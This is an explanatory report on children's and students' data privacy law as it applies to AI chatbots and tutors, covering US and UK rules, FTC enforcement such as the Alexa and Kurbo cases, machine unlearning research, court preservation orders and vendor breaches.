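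Another part of S. 4199 restricts much more than training. Once the FTC had issued regulations, a company could use what a minor typed only to respond during the current session, within a time limit set by the FTC, or to address risks of harm. The tutor could check the girl's essay, but the company could not use the essay to fix an ordinary fault, and the tutor could not remember next week that she finds fractions hard. A parent might welcome that restriction on a companion app but not on a tutor.

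California's SB 1119, which Newsom also signed on September 10, takes a less direct approach. It protects under-18s who use companion chatbots, which it defines broadly by whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general-purpose chatbot with a memory probably qualifies. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the limits on data start on July 1, 2027. A company may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share that information only as "necessary" to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to meet legal obligations.

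SB 1119's limits on data do not mention training. They let a company use data to "provide or maintain" a service, while the student privacy law also allows "developing" and "improving" one. A court could infer that the Legislature left those words out on purpose. Training a general model on the girl's chats is not necessary to answer her, so SB 1119 probably forbids it. Fine-tuning the chatbot to handle dangerous requests better might be necessary to protect users' safety, and the company could again de-identify the chats first.

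SB 1119 would help the girl at home more than COPPA does. Her false birth year makes her appear to be 14, which is still under the law's age limit of 18. The company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the same data protections. It must also turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations for children by default, and only a parent can turn it on. But the law does not let families sue over violations of its data limits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

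| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Rule on training | Main opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1159 | Enacted; school provisions start January 2027 | Pupils using school products | Bans it by name | De-identified data and the product improvement clause |
| California SB 1119 | Enacted; data limits start July 2027 | Under-18s using companion chatbots | Does not name it, but limits use to what is "necessary" | Safety uses and de-identified data |
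| S. 4199 | Bill in Congress | Under-18s using any AI chatbot | Bans it by name | Finding and addressing risks of harm |

Few other states restrict training. In *Common Chatbot Provisions February 2026*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted state and federal chatbot legislation by subject for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Only a small group of proposals would limit training on minors' data, and they cited bills in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont. The state laws enacted by April mostly dealt with other matters. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes new laws in Oregon, Washington, Idaho and Nebraska that focus on telling users they are talking to software and on protecting their safety. The Tennessee law it lists stops AI systems from posing as mental health professionals.

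Earlier attempts also show how hard it has been to pass a ban. One version of California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from "knowingly or recklessly" using a child's personal information to train or fine-tune the AI products it covered, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* reports that Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025 but signed a milder one on companion chatbots. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3735*, a bill to amend the state's student privacy law, would let a company's AI train on pupils' information for school purposes or to improve the "operability and functionality" of its service. It would expressly permit the fine-tuning that California seems to have banned.

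Opponents of AB 1159 argued that a ban would keep useful tools out of classrooms. The College Board, which runs the SAT, told legislators that the bill would "effectively" bar California students from tools that use AI responsibly. The committee replied that companies could still train on de-identified information. That option would help a company building a writing tutor less, because essays are hard to de-identify. The company could still buy essays written for training, which would cost more but would give pupils a real choice about contributing.

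### What AI companies' own terms promise

Large AI companies have already agreed by contract not to train on much of this data. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse wrote that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise not to train on student data in their education products, and cited this as evidence that the ban was workable. OpenAI made the same promise in its contract of nearly $17 million with California State University, according to The Markup.

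Similar terms apply to many companies that rent a model. Since March 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained on data that business customers send through its programming interface, and Anthropic's commercial terms also rule out such training. If the tutor company uses one of these services, the provider's standard terms should keep the girl's essay out of its general model, but they do not stop the tutor company from fine-tuning its own product on the essay. Free services can be riskier. In 2025, Google's terms for the unpaid Gemini programming interface let it use developers' submissions to improve its products, but barred developers from using the interface in apps aimed at under-18s.

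Personal accounts have had weaker and less consistent protection:

- **OpenAI** trained on chats in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 let parents opt their teenagers out, so a teenager's chats were not excluded automatically.
- **Google** said in 2025 that it would not train on the chats of under-13s who used Gemini through accounts their parents supervised.
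- **Microsoft** excluded signed-in users under 18 from training for the consumer version of Copilot.
- **Anthropic**, which bars under-18s, began asking users of Claude in August 2025 to let it train on their chats, with the permission switched on unless they changed it.

These promises work only if the company knows the user's age. If a child tells Microsoft she is 30, she looks like an adult whose chats it may use for training. OpenAI's approach in 2025 offered even less protection. It would have left training on for a child who claimed to be 14, and her parents could not opt her out of an account they did not know existed.

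A company can also change its terms. The FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. A company that announces the change and applies it only to new data has much more freedom, and a child who depends on the product for schoolwork may not feel able to leave. The sponsor of AB 1159 cited the risk of such changes as one reason to put the promise into law, so that schools would not have to negotiate with each vendor or hope that none changed its policy.

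## Deleting data, and models built from it

A company that keeps the girl's essay for ten years could change its terms at any point in that time, and deleting the essay ends that risk. The FTC made this argument in 1999, when it proposed the first COPPA Rule and called timely deletion "the ultimate protection against misuse or unauthorized disclosure", but at that stage it only encouraged companies to delete data. In 2013 it barred them from keeping children's data for longer than was "reasonably necessary". Bedoya (2025), an FTC commissioner at the time, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that a wave of companies then claimed it was reasonably necessary to keep the data forever.

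### How long a company may keep a child's data

The FTC rejected that claim in its 2025 amendments to the COPPA Rule. Under § 312.10, an operator may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected. The operator must then delete the information securely, and may never keep it indefinitely. It must also publish, in its online notice, a written retention policy that states why it collects the information, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

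The purpose for collecting data can differ from the business need for keeping it. In the Federal Trade Commission's example, a company collects information to let a user log in, then keeps it after the user leaves because it has a duty to keep records. The tutor company might write that it collects essays to give feedback, keeps them until the end of the school year so that pupils can revise them, and deletes them within 30 days after that. A policy of keeping essays "for as long as our business requires" would not comply, because it gives no timeframe.

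The FTC set no maximum retention period. One commenter wanted companies to state the period for each category of data in days, weeks, months or years. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that a fixed limit would encourage companies to keep data for the full time allowed. Industry groups wanted exceptions for saved game scores and lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it lets a company count its retention period from the child's last use of the service or the end of a subscription. If a child uses an AI tutor from age 6 to age 12, the company could therefore keep all six years of conversations, provided it can show that it reasonably needs the old ones.

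For AI, an important question is whether improving a product justifies keeping the data. The FTC proposed barring companies from keeping children's data "for a secondary purpose", and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether that phrase covered improving a service. The FTC replied that a company may have several purposes, including improvement, if it discloses each one along with the business need and the timeframe. The FTC then dropped the phrase because it had caused confusion. It also declined a proposal from EPIC, a privacy group, to allow retention only as necessary and proportionate to provide the service that the child or parent requested.

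So § 312.10 limits how long the tutor company can keep the essay for training its own model, but does not stop it from naming training as a purpose. The company could say it needs the essay until the training run ends, or that it also needs it for the next model and the one after that. The FTC has not said how many models a company can keep the essay for, though keeping it for every future model would amount to indefinite retention.

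Deleting data immediately can remove the need for parental consent. In 2017, the FTC began applying an exception for recordings of a child's voice as enforcement policy. The exception would suit a talking toy that deletes the recording of a child's question as soon as it has answered. The company's online notice still has to explain how it uses the recordings and that it deletes them immediately. A safe harbor program asked the FTC to extend the exception to photos, such as a selfie that a child uploads to get a cartoon version of her face. The FTC declined, so an AI image app for children needs a parent's consent even if it deletes the selfie within seconds.

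### Who can demand deletion

Under COPPA, a parent has the right to have a child's data deleted without giving a reason or waiting for the retention period to end. But the risk of losing the account discourages parents from asking while the child still needs the product. The child has no right to deletion under COPPA.

FERPA gives parents and pupils no right to deletion and sets no general limit on how long a school may keep records. It also forbids a school to destroy a record while a parent's request to see it is pending. In practice, the district's contract protects the essay in the licensed tutor by requiring its deletion when the contract ends.

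Under the UK GDPR, the pupil herself can ask a company to erase her data. She can do so if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or relied on consent to collect it for an online service offered to children. The company normally has a month to respond. The right is meant particularly for people who agreed to something as children and understood the risks only later, so she could still ask at 25. It has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims.

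These rights clearly cover the saved essay, which a company can find and delete. It is much less clear whether they cover a model trained on the essay, because COPPA lets parents delete "personal information" and a model's parameters do not obviously fit that description. The FTC took different approaches to the models in two cases.

### Amazon and the Alexa recordings

Amazon began selling a children's version of its Echo smart speaker in May 2018. Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant, recorded each request as an audio file and a written transcript. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, with their names, birth dates and genders, by the time the Department of Justice filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) on the FTC's behalf. By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child had not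 used the profile for years.

Amazon said it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely to answer the child, let parents review old recordings, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that Alexa needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping it forever. The complaint also described the recordings as a valuable data bank for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech patterns and accents differ from adults'.

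Parents could ask Amazon to delete the recordings, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio. When a parent pressed "delete recording", the transcript disappeared from the screen, but Amazon kept it in other storage and continued to use it to improve its products. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but left indefinite retention as the default.

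The complaint also covered location data from the Alexa app, which adults used too. In February 2018, Amazon discovered that it was keeping locations users had asked it to delete, because the requests did not reach copies in secondary storage. It marked the problem as corrected that October, found the following April that it was not, and kept finding new deletion errors until early 2022. Even with Amazon's resources, the company had trouble deleting ordinary stored data, and a company that cannot find every copy of a file is unlikely to do better with a model.

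Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid $25 million, according to the Department of Justice. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) required Amazon to identify children's profiles that nobody had used for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child came back. Amazon also had to honour the deletion requests it had received.

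Once Amazon has deleted data, the order bars it from using that data to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models and inferences. But the order expressly allows Amazon to keep using any model it built before the deletion, including models trained on the deleted recordings.

The ban on reuse, the only clause about training, also appears to contain a numbering mistake. It refers to deletions under two paragraphs that deal with public notices, instead of the two that require Amazon to act on requests from users and parents. A court would probably correct this, and Amazon could hardly reuse data it had really deleted.

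Bedoya returned to the Alexa case in his 2025 statement because AI developers were racing to acquire training data. He wrote that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely. He also listed four other companies that the FTC had accused since 2022 of keeping data indefinitely. They included Edmodo and Microsoft, which had kept data from children who never finished creating an Xbox account.

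### WW and the Kurbo algorithms

Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children and teenagers owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. Children as young as eight used it to record their weight, food and exercise. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and the app still let them in. According to Axios' *FTC* (2022), the complaint also alleged that WW deleted children's data only when a parent asked, even if the account had been dormant for years.

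The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, far less than Amazon's penalty, but the other terms were stricter. They had to destroy the data they had collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents now agreed to let them keep it (FTC, 2022). They could keep a child's new data for no more than a year after the child last used the app.

The companies also had to destroy "affected work product", defined as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from Kurbo (quoted in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022). They had 90 days to do this and had to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the companies had to destroy a model even if most of its training data was lawful.

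Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or algorithm deletion. The FTC used it in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that built face recognition software from users' pictures. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies Kurbo as the first COPPA case to include it. The reasoning is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to collect, and a fine alone may be less than the model is worth.

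The FTC did not explain why it made Kurbo destroy its models but did not require the same of Amazon a year later. One likely reason is that Kurbo never had valid consent, so its use of the data was unlawful from the start. Amazon's main offence was keeping data too long and ignoring requests to delete it, and much of its training may have happened while it still held the recordings lawfully. Practical considerations may also have mattered. The FTC does not appear to have identified any particular model that Kurbo had to destroy, and a weight-loss app could probably rebuild whatever it had fairly cheaply, whereas Alexa's speech recognition served well over 100 million devices.

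### Why a large model is harder to clean

A large language model is more like Alexa than Kurbo, and removing one child's data from it is even harder. Training consists of hundreds of thousands of adjustments, and the girl's essay might contribute to one of them. That adjustment changes billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment starts from the result. Nobody can simply subtract the essay's contribution at the end, because without the essay all the later adjustments would have been slightly different too.

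For most essays the effect on a general model would be too small to notice, but models sometimes memorize text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, checked 1,800 passages that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. Later work by the same group found that larger models memorize more, and that training repeatedly on the same text also increases memorization. A tutoring company that trains repeatedly on a small set of pupils' essays creates a greater risk for each pupil than a developer that uses her essay once among trillions of words.

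Retraining the model without the essay is the sure remedy, and for a small model it may take an afternoon. But Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and no company will repeat that each time a parent asks for a deletion.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster form of exact retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). A company divides its training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines the models' answers. If a parent asks the company to delete her child's data, it retrains only the model trained on that data, starting from a copy it saved before using the data. On two fairly simple tasks, this was about 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining everything.

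Splitting training data into separately trained parts saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If a company splits its data into 20 parts and receives 50 requests spread at random across them, it must retrain an expected 20 × (1 − (19/20)^50) parts, or between 18 and 19. It could reduce this number by keeping each school district's data in one part, so that a district's departure would affect only that part. The method also works poorly for large language models, because much of their ability comes from learning from all the data together.

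### How well approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted text, without retraining it. A common method runs training in reverse on that text, adjusting the parameters to make the model less likely to produce it, while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but researchers have repeatedly found that the information remains in the model.

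- In *MUSE* (2024), Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But with all but one, tests could still reveal to a serious degree which text the model had been made to forget. Many of the methods also damaged the model's other abilities, and they coped poorly with one request after another.
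- In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models had kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After compression the figure was 83%.
- In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then asked about the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on information from their initial training.

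The last two results suggest that these methods mostly hide information. Hiding it may be enough to stop a classmate from coaxing the girl's story out of the tutor, but it is not deletion. The experiments involved famous books, news and general facts, which usually appear many times in a model's training data. A single essay might be easier to remove, though it would be harder to tell whether the removal had worked.

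More reliable unlearning takes more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly randomized copy to imitate the result. On small artificial tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on clean data, using 60% to 80% as much computing as retraining. A developer willing to use that much computing might prefer to retrain and be certain the knowledge is gone.

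A regulator would also struggle to verify the deletion. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper on auditing that training with and without a particular record can produce the same parameters, so examining the finished model cannot prove that a company removed the record. The regulator would need reliable logs of how the company trained the model, and Kurbo's sworn statement would be weak evidence without them.

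### An algorithm deletion order against a general-purpose model

Suppose the FTC found that the home chatbot's company had knowingly trained its main model on chats from thousands of children under 13, without their parents' consent. If the order used Kurbo's wording, the company would have to:

1. work out which chats came from children, including those who had lied about their age;
2. trace every training run that used those chats;
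3. destroy each resulting model, with its backups, and any other model built from it;
4. train a replacement on the remaining data.

The first step could require the company to analyse the age of all its users, which raises the privacy problems of age checks again. The third step could affect many other models, because companies fine-tune each other's models and train smaller models on larger ones' answers. All of these derived models would exist "in part" because of the children's chats. A tutoring company that rented the original model could lose its product without having done anything wrong. If the developer had published the model's parameters, thousands of people might have copies that no order could recall.

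Defenders of an order to delete a model would say that the developer's loss is meant to deter. A developer that expects to keep its model whatever happens can treat a fine as the price of the data, and Amazon's settlement gives it some reason to expect that. But the loss would bear no relation to how much the chats contributed to the model. If millions of people used the model, deleting it over a small fraction of its training data would punish them too. A regulator may never dare to use such a drastic remedy.

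US courts do not appear to have ruled on algorithm deletion in a contested case, since the companies that accepted it did so in settlements. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that regulators may order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model, but it expects them to act proportionately and consider lesser measures first.

A more realistic order might let the company run the model until a fixed date but require it to train the successor without the children's chats or the old model's answers. Leading developers replace their models every few months anyway. The company would still get some benefit from the data until then, which a fine could take into account.

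Keeping the data out of the model in the first place costs much less than removing it later. A developer can exclude chats from school products and from accounts that its software judges to belong to minors, then filter the rest for signs such as "I'm in seventh grade". Some evidence suggests that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training, which added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. It was far harder to teach the missing material to the resulting models than to models treated after training. But children's chats lack the distinctive vocabulary of weapons biology, and a filter would miss many of them because a child's question about a recipe, for example, can look just like an adult's.

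Separate storage works well for facts about one pupil, because the company can delete a note such as "finds fractions hard" from the tutor's memory without changing the model. But storing such notes doesn't improve the tutor's explanations of fractions for other pupils, and the Alexa case shows that a company can lose track of copies in databases too.

If the tutor company does want to train on pupils' work, it can store what the model learns in a separate part that can be deleted. A method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter, to use with it. The company could train one adapter for each district and delete it when the contract ends. If a parent objects, it could delete the adapter and train a new one without the disputed essays. This achieves exact deletion at a price a small company can afford. It works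 only if the company never merges the adapter into the main model and never trains another model on the adapted model's answers, so the company has to keep records of what data it used to train each model and adapter.

Algorithm deletion is therefore a practical remedy for the tutor if the company plans for it. For a general-purpose model already trained on children's chats, it remains closer to a threat than a practical remedy, and filtering data before training provides most of the protection.

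### When a court orders a company to keep the chats

A court order can stop a company from deleting a child's chats. In their copyright suit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and other publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order expressly covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete, and it made no exception for minors.

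OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It objected to the order but had to comply, and it stored the logs separately with restricted access. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved. That November, the magistrate judge ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. If the girl had deleted a chat about her health in the summer of 2025, OpenAI would still have kept a copy.

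COPPA does not clearly resolve the conflict between deleting children's data and preserving it for litigation. Google asked the FTC for flexibility to keep such data in response to legal demands such as preservation letters. The FTC answered that a company could set a reasonable retention period for that purpose, but nobody knows in advance how long a lawsuit will last. The parent's right to deletion under COPPA has no written exception for litigation, whereas UK law has one. In practice a company will obey a court order to keep the data, and the FTC would be unlikely to penalise it. An order to destroy a model could cause the same difficulty, because the model may be evidence in someone else's case.

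Judges can reduce the harm by asking for a sample instead of everything, as the publishers eventually accepted, and by setting an end date. Companies can prevent it more reliably by not keeping logs. The 2025 order did not affect business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI stores neither the prompt nor the answer once it has replied, but it did cover API customers on standard terms. A pupil's conversations with a tutor built on OpenAI's models could therefore have been preserved or not, depending on an agreement that neither she nor her district had signed.

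## Holding vendors and their suppliers to account

The girl's district signed a contract with one company, but her conversations with the homework tutor pass through several. The tutor company sends each question to the model provider, and both companies rent computers from a cloud host, which stores the logs. The tutor's app also includes another company's software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code, which in this case reports what pupils click on. The girl's mother has probably never heard of these suppliers, and the three laws differ on who has to answer to her if one of them mishandles the data.

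### What each company owes

FERPA directly binds only the district. The Education Department cannot fine the tutor company, but if the department finds that the company improperly passed on pupils' records, the district that supplied them must deny the company access to such records for at least five years. The company could still sell to other districts, and the department appears never to have imposed the ban. In practice, the district relies on its contract with the company. The model provider owes the district only what the tutor company wrote into its own contract with the provider, and the cloud host is separated from the district by one more contract.

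Under the COPPA Rule, an operator counts as collecting data if its agent or service provider collects it, or if the operator benefits from letting someone else collect data directly from its users. The tutor company is therefore responsible for the data the analytics code collects, even if it never sees what the code sends. The code's maker is also liable, but only if it actually knows that it is collecting data from users of a children's service.

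UK law binds every company that handles the data. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. A British school would be the controller and the tutor company its processor, unless the company used the chats for its own purposes, which would make it a controller too. The tutor company needs the school's written authorisation to bring in a model provider, must impose the same duties on the provider, and remains fully liable to the school if the provider fails to meet them. The ICO can also fine a processor directly. It first did so in March 2025, fining Advanced Computer Software Group, a health service supplier, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack that exposed 79,404 people's data.

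| | FERPA | COPPA | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| School or district | Bound directly | Not an operator, but may consent for parents | Controller |
| Tutor company | Bound by contract; risks the five-year bar | Operator, bound directly | Processor, or controller for its own uses |
| Model provider and cloud host | Bound by whatever terms the tutor company passes on | The tutor company must vet them | Processors, bound directly |
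| Maker of the analytics code | Bound by whatever terms the tutor company passes on | The tutor company answers for it; bound directly if it knows the users are children | Processor, or controller for its own uses |

### Other companies' code: Apitor and Naviance

In September 2025 the FTC acted against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. Children programmed the robots with a free app, and on Android devices they had to turn on location sharing to connect the toy. Apitor had built an SDK called JPush into the app. The FTC alleged that the app sent children's precise locations to JPush's servers without their parents' knowledge, and that JPush's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the app had been sending the data since 2022, and thousands of children were affected.

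Apitor claimed in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA. In its advice to other companies after the case, the FTC pointed out that the SDK provider's policy mentioned location tracking, so Apitor could have discovered the problem by reading it. The settlement requires Apitor to make sure any third-party software it uses complies with the Rule, and to delete the data it collected unlawfully unless parents consent to Apitor keeping it. The $500,000 penalty is suspended because Apitor cannot pay. The case did not name JPush's developer, which received the locations.

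A similar problem arose in schools with Naviance, a college advising platform owned by PowerSchool. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026), students sued, alleging that tracking code on the site sent data including their names, ID numbers, photographs and survey responses to Google, Microsoft and an analytics company called Heap. PowerSchool and the Chicago public schools agreed to pay $17.25 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about 10 million families could share the money, which comes to less than $2 each before legal fees if they all claim. M-A Chronicle, a Californian student newspaper, reported that Google, Microsoft, Heap and another analytics company, Hotjar, had also agreed to delete the data they stored, and that the final approval hearing was set for August 19, 2026.

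The Naviance plaintiffs relied on wiretapping and state student records laws. Many of the plaintiffs were too old for COPPA to cover in any case, because Naviance mainly serves teenagers preparing for college.

### Two breaches: Illuminate and PowerSchool

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track attendance, grades, behaviour and mental health. Between December 28, 2021 and January 8, 2022, a hacker used a former employee's login to get into its databases. The FTC said the breach affected 10.1 million students and that the stolen data included health information. It alleged that one of Illuminate's suppliers had warned the company about numerous security weaknesses almost two years earlier. Illuminate also failed to tell schools about the breach as quickly as it had promised.

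California, New York and Connecticut settled with Illuminate in November 2025 for $5.1 million. WXXI News' *NY, other states settle with educational tech firm over data breach* (2025) reports that the breach affected 3 million students in California, 1.7 million in New York and nearly 30,000 in Connecticut, so Illuminate paid a little over $1 per student. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), this was the first enforcement action under Connecticut's student privacy law and under California's, which had been in force for nearly ten years.

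The FTC reached its own settlement with Illuminate and finalised it on June 5, 2026. Illuminate must run a security program, delete data it does not reasonably need for the products its customers request, and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. It did not have to pay a penalty because the FTC brought the case under the general FTC Act, which, unlike the COPPA Rule, usually does not allow penalties for a first offence. The order lasts only ten years, while FTC orders have long lasted twenty, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. But the FTC strengthened the order after public comment. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC adopted many of the group's recommendations on limiting the data Illuminate holds.

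The breach at PowerSchool in December 2024 was much larger. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that it affected nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 school districts. According to Labaton, a law firm suing on their behalf, hackers used the stolen password of an employee at Movate, a PowerSchool contractor. They took Social Security numbers, medical information and special education plans, and PowerSchool learned of the theft only when the hackers demanded a ransom. The company paid $2.85 million, M-A Chronicle reports, but another criminal later used the same data to extort individual districts. Matthew Lane, a college student who was 19 at the time, pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence in October 2025.

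A federal court in San Diego is handling the lawsuits together. In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of them, including the school districts' claims that PowerSchool broke its contracts. He also let claims proceed against Bain Capital, PowerSchool's majority owner, because its part in the company's cybersecurity "went beyond what an ordinary investor would do", as Grande reported in *PowerSchool, Bain Can't Skirt MDL Over Student Data Breach* (2026). A week later he ruled that Movate must face negligence claims. No court has yet found any of these companies liable. But after these rulings, the girl's family might be able to sue the tutor's model provider or cloud host for negligence if its carelessness caused her data to leak, even though it had no contract with her district.

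In Canada, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta found in November 2025 that school boards had left important privacy and security terms out of their contracts with PowerSchool and had not properly supervised its remote access to their systems.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

The case closest to the girl's tutor is "Ed", a chatbot that the Los Angeles school district launched in March 2024. The district, the second largest in the US, had hired a startup called AllHere to build it for $6 million. Until then, AllHere had mainly sold schools a system for texting parents about absences. Ed used grades, attendance and special education records to answer questions from pupils and their families.

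Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineering director at AllHere, warned the district that Ed handled this data badly. Keierleber (2024) reported his three main allegations in *Whistleblower*. He said Ed put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question, and unnecessarily shared those prompts with other companies, which logged them. He also said Ed sent seven of every eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan and Sweden. In source code that Whiteley provided, the message "Hello" was enough to bring up a pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. The prompts went through a Microsoft service connected to ChatGPT.

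The district's contract was meant to prevent this. It required AllHere to follow the district's security policies, and the district said the company could not store student data outside the US without written consent. AllHere might have argued that a foreign server can answer a prompt without storing it, although that would not explain the logs. The contract also gave the district no practical way to see what each prompt contained, and the contents became known only because an insider revealed them. The district said it had reviewed the platform closely for compliance with privacy law, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

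AllHere furloughed most of its staff in June 2024, and the district, which had paid the company $3 million, switched Ed off about three months after the launch. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and in November federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. She has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026). The FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in February 2026, and he resigned in June. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that he denies wrongdoing and that prosecutors had not charged him.

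The criminal case against Smith-Griffin concerns investors' money, so it is unlikely to establish what happened to the pupils' data. The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024 but does not appear to have published any findings, and there is no public count of the pupils affected. The district said its data would keep the same protections "regardless of what happens to AllHere as a company". But a bankrupt company cannot pay much in damages, and a five-year ban on access to student records has no effect on a company that has closed.

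Los Angeles has since become much more cautious. In September 2026 it blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

### What contracts must contain

The 2025 amendments to the COPPA Rule added a duty to check suppliers before giving them a child's data. The tutor company must take reasonable steps to determine that each supplier can keep the data secure and confidential, and must get a written assurance that the supplier will do so. It would need such an assurance from the model provider, the cloud host and the maker of the analytics code.

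The assurance covers security but not what a supplier does with the data. JPush could have promised to keep children's locations secure and still used them for advertising. The Rule also does not require the operator to audit its suppliers, and a supplier may not keep its written promise. Illuminate, for example, had publicly claimed to protect its data.

Some states specify what a school's contract with a vendor must contain. New York's Education Law 2-d requires a vendor to submit a security and privacy plan, explain how it will hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and tell the school about a breach within seven days of discovering it. The district must publish key information about each contract on its website. The state can fine a vendor that breaks the law and bar it from student data for up to five years.

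Illinois law requires a written agreement before a vendor receives students' data. The school must publish the agreement and a list, updated twice a year, of the outside companies to which the vendor passes the data. A parent in Illinois can therefore look up which AI model provider receives student data from a vendor, a right that FERPA, the federal student privacy law, does not give parents.

Small districts rarely have lawyers to negotiate these terms, so many use a shared contract. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools and technology companies, publishes one called the National Data Privacy Agreement. A vendor that negotiates it with one district can also sign a "general offer" that lets other districts in the state adopt the same terms by signing. The agreement also requires the vendor to bind its subcontractors in writing. Sharing a contract saves districts a great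 deal of work, but it may be that none of them has checked whether the vendor keeps its promises.

A contract can also go out of date when a vendor adds AI to a product the district already uses. *Safety Review of AI Tools in Education* (the law firm Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost, 2026) advises districts to ask for notice of any change in terms that could involve AI, because the new feature may go beyond what they agreed to. Even with notice, a district may have little choice. In November 2026, Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI to keep using its search engine (Yu, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, 2026). Los Angeles Unified, which had blocked generative AI two months earlier, said it was reviewing the announcement.

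### Safe harbor programs

COPPA's safe harbor programs do some of the checking that districts and parents cannot. A company that joins one and follows its guidelines counts as complying with the COPPA Rule. The program must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that fall short. But members pay the program that inspects them and can leave for another if it is too strict, which gives programs an incentive to be lenient.

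The programs have a mixed record, at best:

- In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe, which ran a safe harbor program as well as other privacy seals, with failing to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases.
- In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked children's websites for other companies' trackers.
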